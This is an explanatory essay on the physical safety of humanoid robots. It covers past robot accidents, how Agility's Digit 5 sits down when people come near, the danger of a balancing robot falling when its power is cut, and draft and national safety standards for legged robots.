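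Short accident accounts can omit the detail that a rule-writer most needs. In 1984, a worker at an American die-casting plant entered a robot's working area while it was running. Layne's summary says that the robot's arm struck him. OSHA's *Robotics*, a reference page from the US workplace-safety regulator, says that the robot pinned him between its back end and a steel safety pole. Posch adds that he had crossed a safety rail to clear up scrap metal, apparently thought the back of the robot was safe, and had finished a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier. An engineer who knew only that the arm had struck someone would have no reason to put a warning on the back of the robot.

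### A humanoid that sits down when people come near

Agility Robotics, an American company, makes a two-legged robot called Digit that moves loads in factories and warehouses. In September 2026 the company unveiled Digit 5, the first version meant to work near people without barriers. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), the robot uses sensors and AI to detect people nearby, and stops or sits down when necessary to avoid a collision.

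*Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which Digit 5 drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner. The robot is responding to a detected person, though the movement looks like fear to a human viewer. Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, said that the response depends on "exactly what sort of human presence is detected". Moving aside, stopping and sitting are sensible whether the person is alert, tired or in pain, so the robot does not need to distinguish between these states.

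Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* defines "cooperative safety" as operating in the same space as people, at a safe distance, without relying on barriers. Keeping a distance simplifies the problem but rules out handovers, as speed and separation monitoring does. Digit 5 also gives visible and audible warnings before it moves, so people take on part of the work of reading the other party. In Collins's terms, a warning light is like a salute because it has one meaning, which workers can learn from a sentence.

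Claims Journal reports that Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites, equal to about 32 years of full-time work by one person. Even if nobody was hurt, the true injury rate could, at 95% confidence, be as high as one in about 22,000 hours, or one every 11 working years. The earlier models also had to stay behind barriers, so their hours are weak evidence of how safely a robot can work without barriers.

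Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) describes a sensor-covered skin that the Italian company is developing to give a humanoid more information about the people it touches. The skin detects force, pressure, contact, temperature and how close something is. The company plans its first shipyard tests for early 2027. The skin could register a push that a camera might miss, but the software would still have to distinguish a deliberate push from a stumble.

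### Why switching off can make things worse

When something goes wrong with an ordinary robot arm, the usual response is to cut its power. Brakes then hold the joints, and a base bolted to the floor keeps the arm upright. A standing humanoid needs its motors to balance, so it falls when they lose power.

A rough calculation gives an idea of the danger. Treat the robot as a uniform rigid rod of height *h* that topples about its feet. Its centre of mass drops by *h*/2, and all the energy this releases goes into rotation. The top of the rod then reaches the floor at

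*v* = √(3*gh*)

If a rigid pole 1.7 metres tall toppled over, its top would hit the ground at about 7 metres per second, more than five times the speed limit for a light robot arm that might strike a forearm. A real humanoid would probably fold at the joints and fall differently, but it could still land on somebody who had pressed the emergency button to protect themselves.

Agility Robotics met this problem in its own designs. Its third-generation Digit had only a remote emergency stop. Engineers then added a safety controller outside the robot, but the robot fell if communication failed, which created risks they had not allowed for. They later put a separate safety computer inside the robot, to act if the main software failed, and added a category 1 stop. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* explains that such a stop keeps the motors powered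 while the machine slows down and then cuts the power.

A controlled stop works well for a lost signal. It offers less protection against a balancing fault, because the robot has to keep balancing until it has stopped. Sitting down early, while everything still works, avoids some of this difficulty, but the robot then has to detect people soon enough to finish sitting before they reach it.

### The unfinished standard for balancing robots

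Most existing robot standards are written for machines that are fixed in place or stable when standing still, according to an IEEE (2025) report on humanoids. A proposal published by BSI lists the gaps: the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that actively balance, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving around, and the standard for service robots does not cover factories.

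ISO 25785-1 should fill the gap. It was a working draft in June 2025, and ISO's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* now lists it as a committee draft under review. It covers self-balancing robots on legs, wheels or anything else, but only in industrial settings, so it would not cover a humanoid in a home or shop. Agility is helping to write it, which gives the committee practical experience and the company a say in the rules for its own products. In December 2026, Robotics & Automation News reported that international safety standards for humanoids were still in development, while the research firm Counterpoint projected that more than 50,000 humanoids would ship that year.

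In September, Jin (2026, *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов*) reported on a different international standard, which tests how well legged robots handle stairs, slopes and obstacles. A robot could do well on these tests and still be dangerous to people nearby.

China has moved faster at the national level. Its first six standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027, and one recommends a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people, about half an adult's strolling pace, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). A single top speed is easy to check and does not require the robot to interpret people's behaviour. But by Zanella and colleagues' calculations for a light robot arm, this speed would be unnecessarily slow near a forearm and too fast near a face.

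Under the same standards, a robot should succeed in at least 90% of attempts to grasp a rigid object with one arm. Beijing Daily illustrates the standards with a robot that brings a cup of water to a seated person, but none of the figures it reports covers whether the person is holding the cup when the robot lets go.

### Asking experts about distance, touch and gaze

*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviews 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025. Most dealt with physical safety, where recent work emphasises avoiding collisions, yielding on contact, and coping with hardware failures and falls. Fewer dealt with cybersecurity, standards, or social and ethical questions such as trust. The review shows which topics researchers have studied most, and a topic with few papers may be neglected, new or hard to study.

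The HRI4Humanoids working group is trying to write standards for some of the cues that these designs avoid. Its survey, *Towards Standards for Human-Robot Interaction for Humanoid Robots*, asks experts about seven kinds of social behaviour: distance, touch, gaze, pointing, body movement (including posture and facial expression), sound and timing. The group wants to turn the answers into standard terms and technical specifications for robots. It has not yet published results, so the survey shows what the group hopes to make explicit but not whether that is possible.

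Some of the seven should be much easier to specify than others. Distance and timing are already measured in metres and seconds, although the right distance varies with the people and the place. The direction of a person's gaze can also be measured, but it has no single meaning, as with the worker who looks away from the wrench. Specifying how the robot should behave is easier than specifying how it should interpret people. For example, a standard could require a robot to turn its head towards an object before reaching for it, and workers would learn what the movement meant.

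HRI4Humanoids is looking for experts in how people interact with each other and with robots, recognising human behaviour, producing human-like behaviour, and humanoids. Someone who has measured handovers can supply numbers that a furniture mover could not. But a questionnaire on its own will probably miss much of what practitioners do, since even surgeons who tried to be thorough left out most of their decisions when teaching. Structured interviews and measurements of people at work could recover some of this.

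In the survey's opening question, experts rate ISO's definition of a humanoid, "a robot with body, head, and limbs, looking and moving like a human", and explain their rating. If they disagree about what counts as moving like a human, they are unlikely to agree quickly on a definition of human-like hesitation.

### Rules that name only easy cases

Digit 5 fits the prediction that a written rule works only for a user who can already recognise the cases it names, though in a way that Polanyi's examples do not suggest. The rule "sit when somebody comes near" depends entirely on detecting people, and it would fail if the cameras missed a crouching worker. Agility's engineers made the rule workable by choosing a case that sensors can recognise. They have not had to teach the robot to tell a steady worker from an unsteady one, because it sits while people are still at a safe distance.

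The accidents involving people who broke or lacked a rule are more varied. When Kenji Urada climbed over a safety fence at a Japanese plant in 1981 and a robot arm crushed him, his colleagues could see what was happening but, according to Posch, did not know that opening the fence would cut the power. They lacked explicit knowledge that one sentence could have supplied. Nobody knows why Urada bypassed the fence. The case of the man who died in 1984 is closer to what Polanyi would expect, because a week of instruction had apparently not enabled him to recognise the back of the robot as part of the hazard.

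Temporary workers might provide a larger test, since they often follow written rules in places they do not know. They account for 98 of the Ohio claims from manufacturing settings, and Suresh and colleagues cite unfamiliar workplaces and insufficient training. But the number of temporary workers who used robots is unknown, so nobody can tell whether they were hurt more often than permanent staff who had the same rules.

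Near misses would be more informative than deaths because they are more common and the person involved can describe what happened. Companies that use robots such as Digit 5 could record how far away each person was and what they were doing when the robot stopped too late. Engineers could then see how often detecting a person's presence was enough, and which accidents the robot could have prevented only by judging the person's balance or attention.
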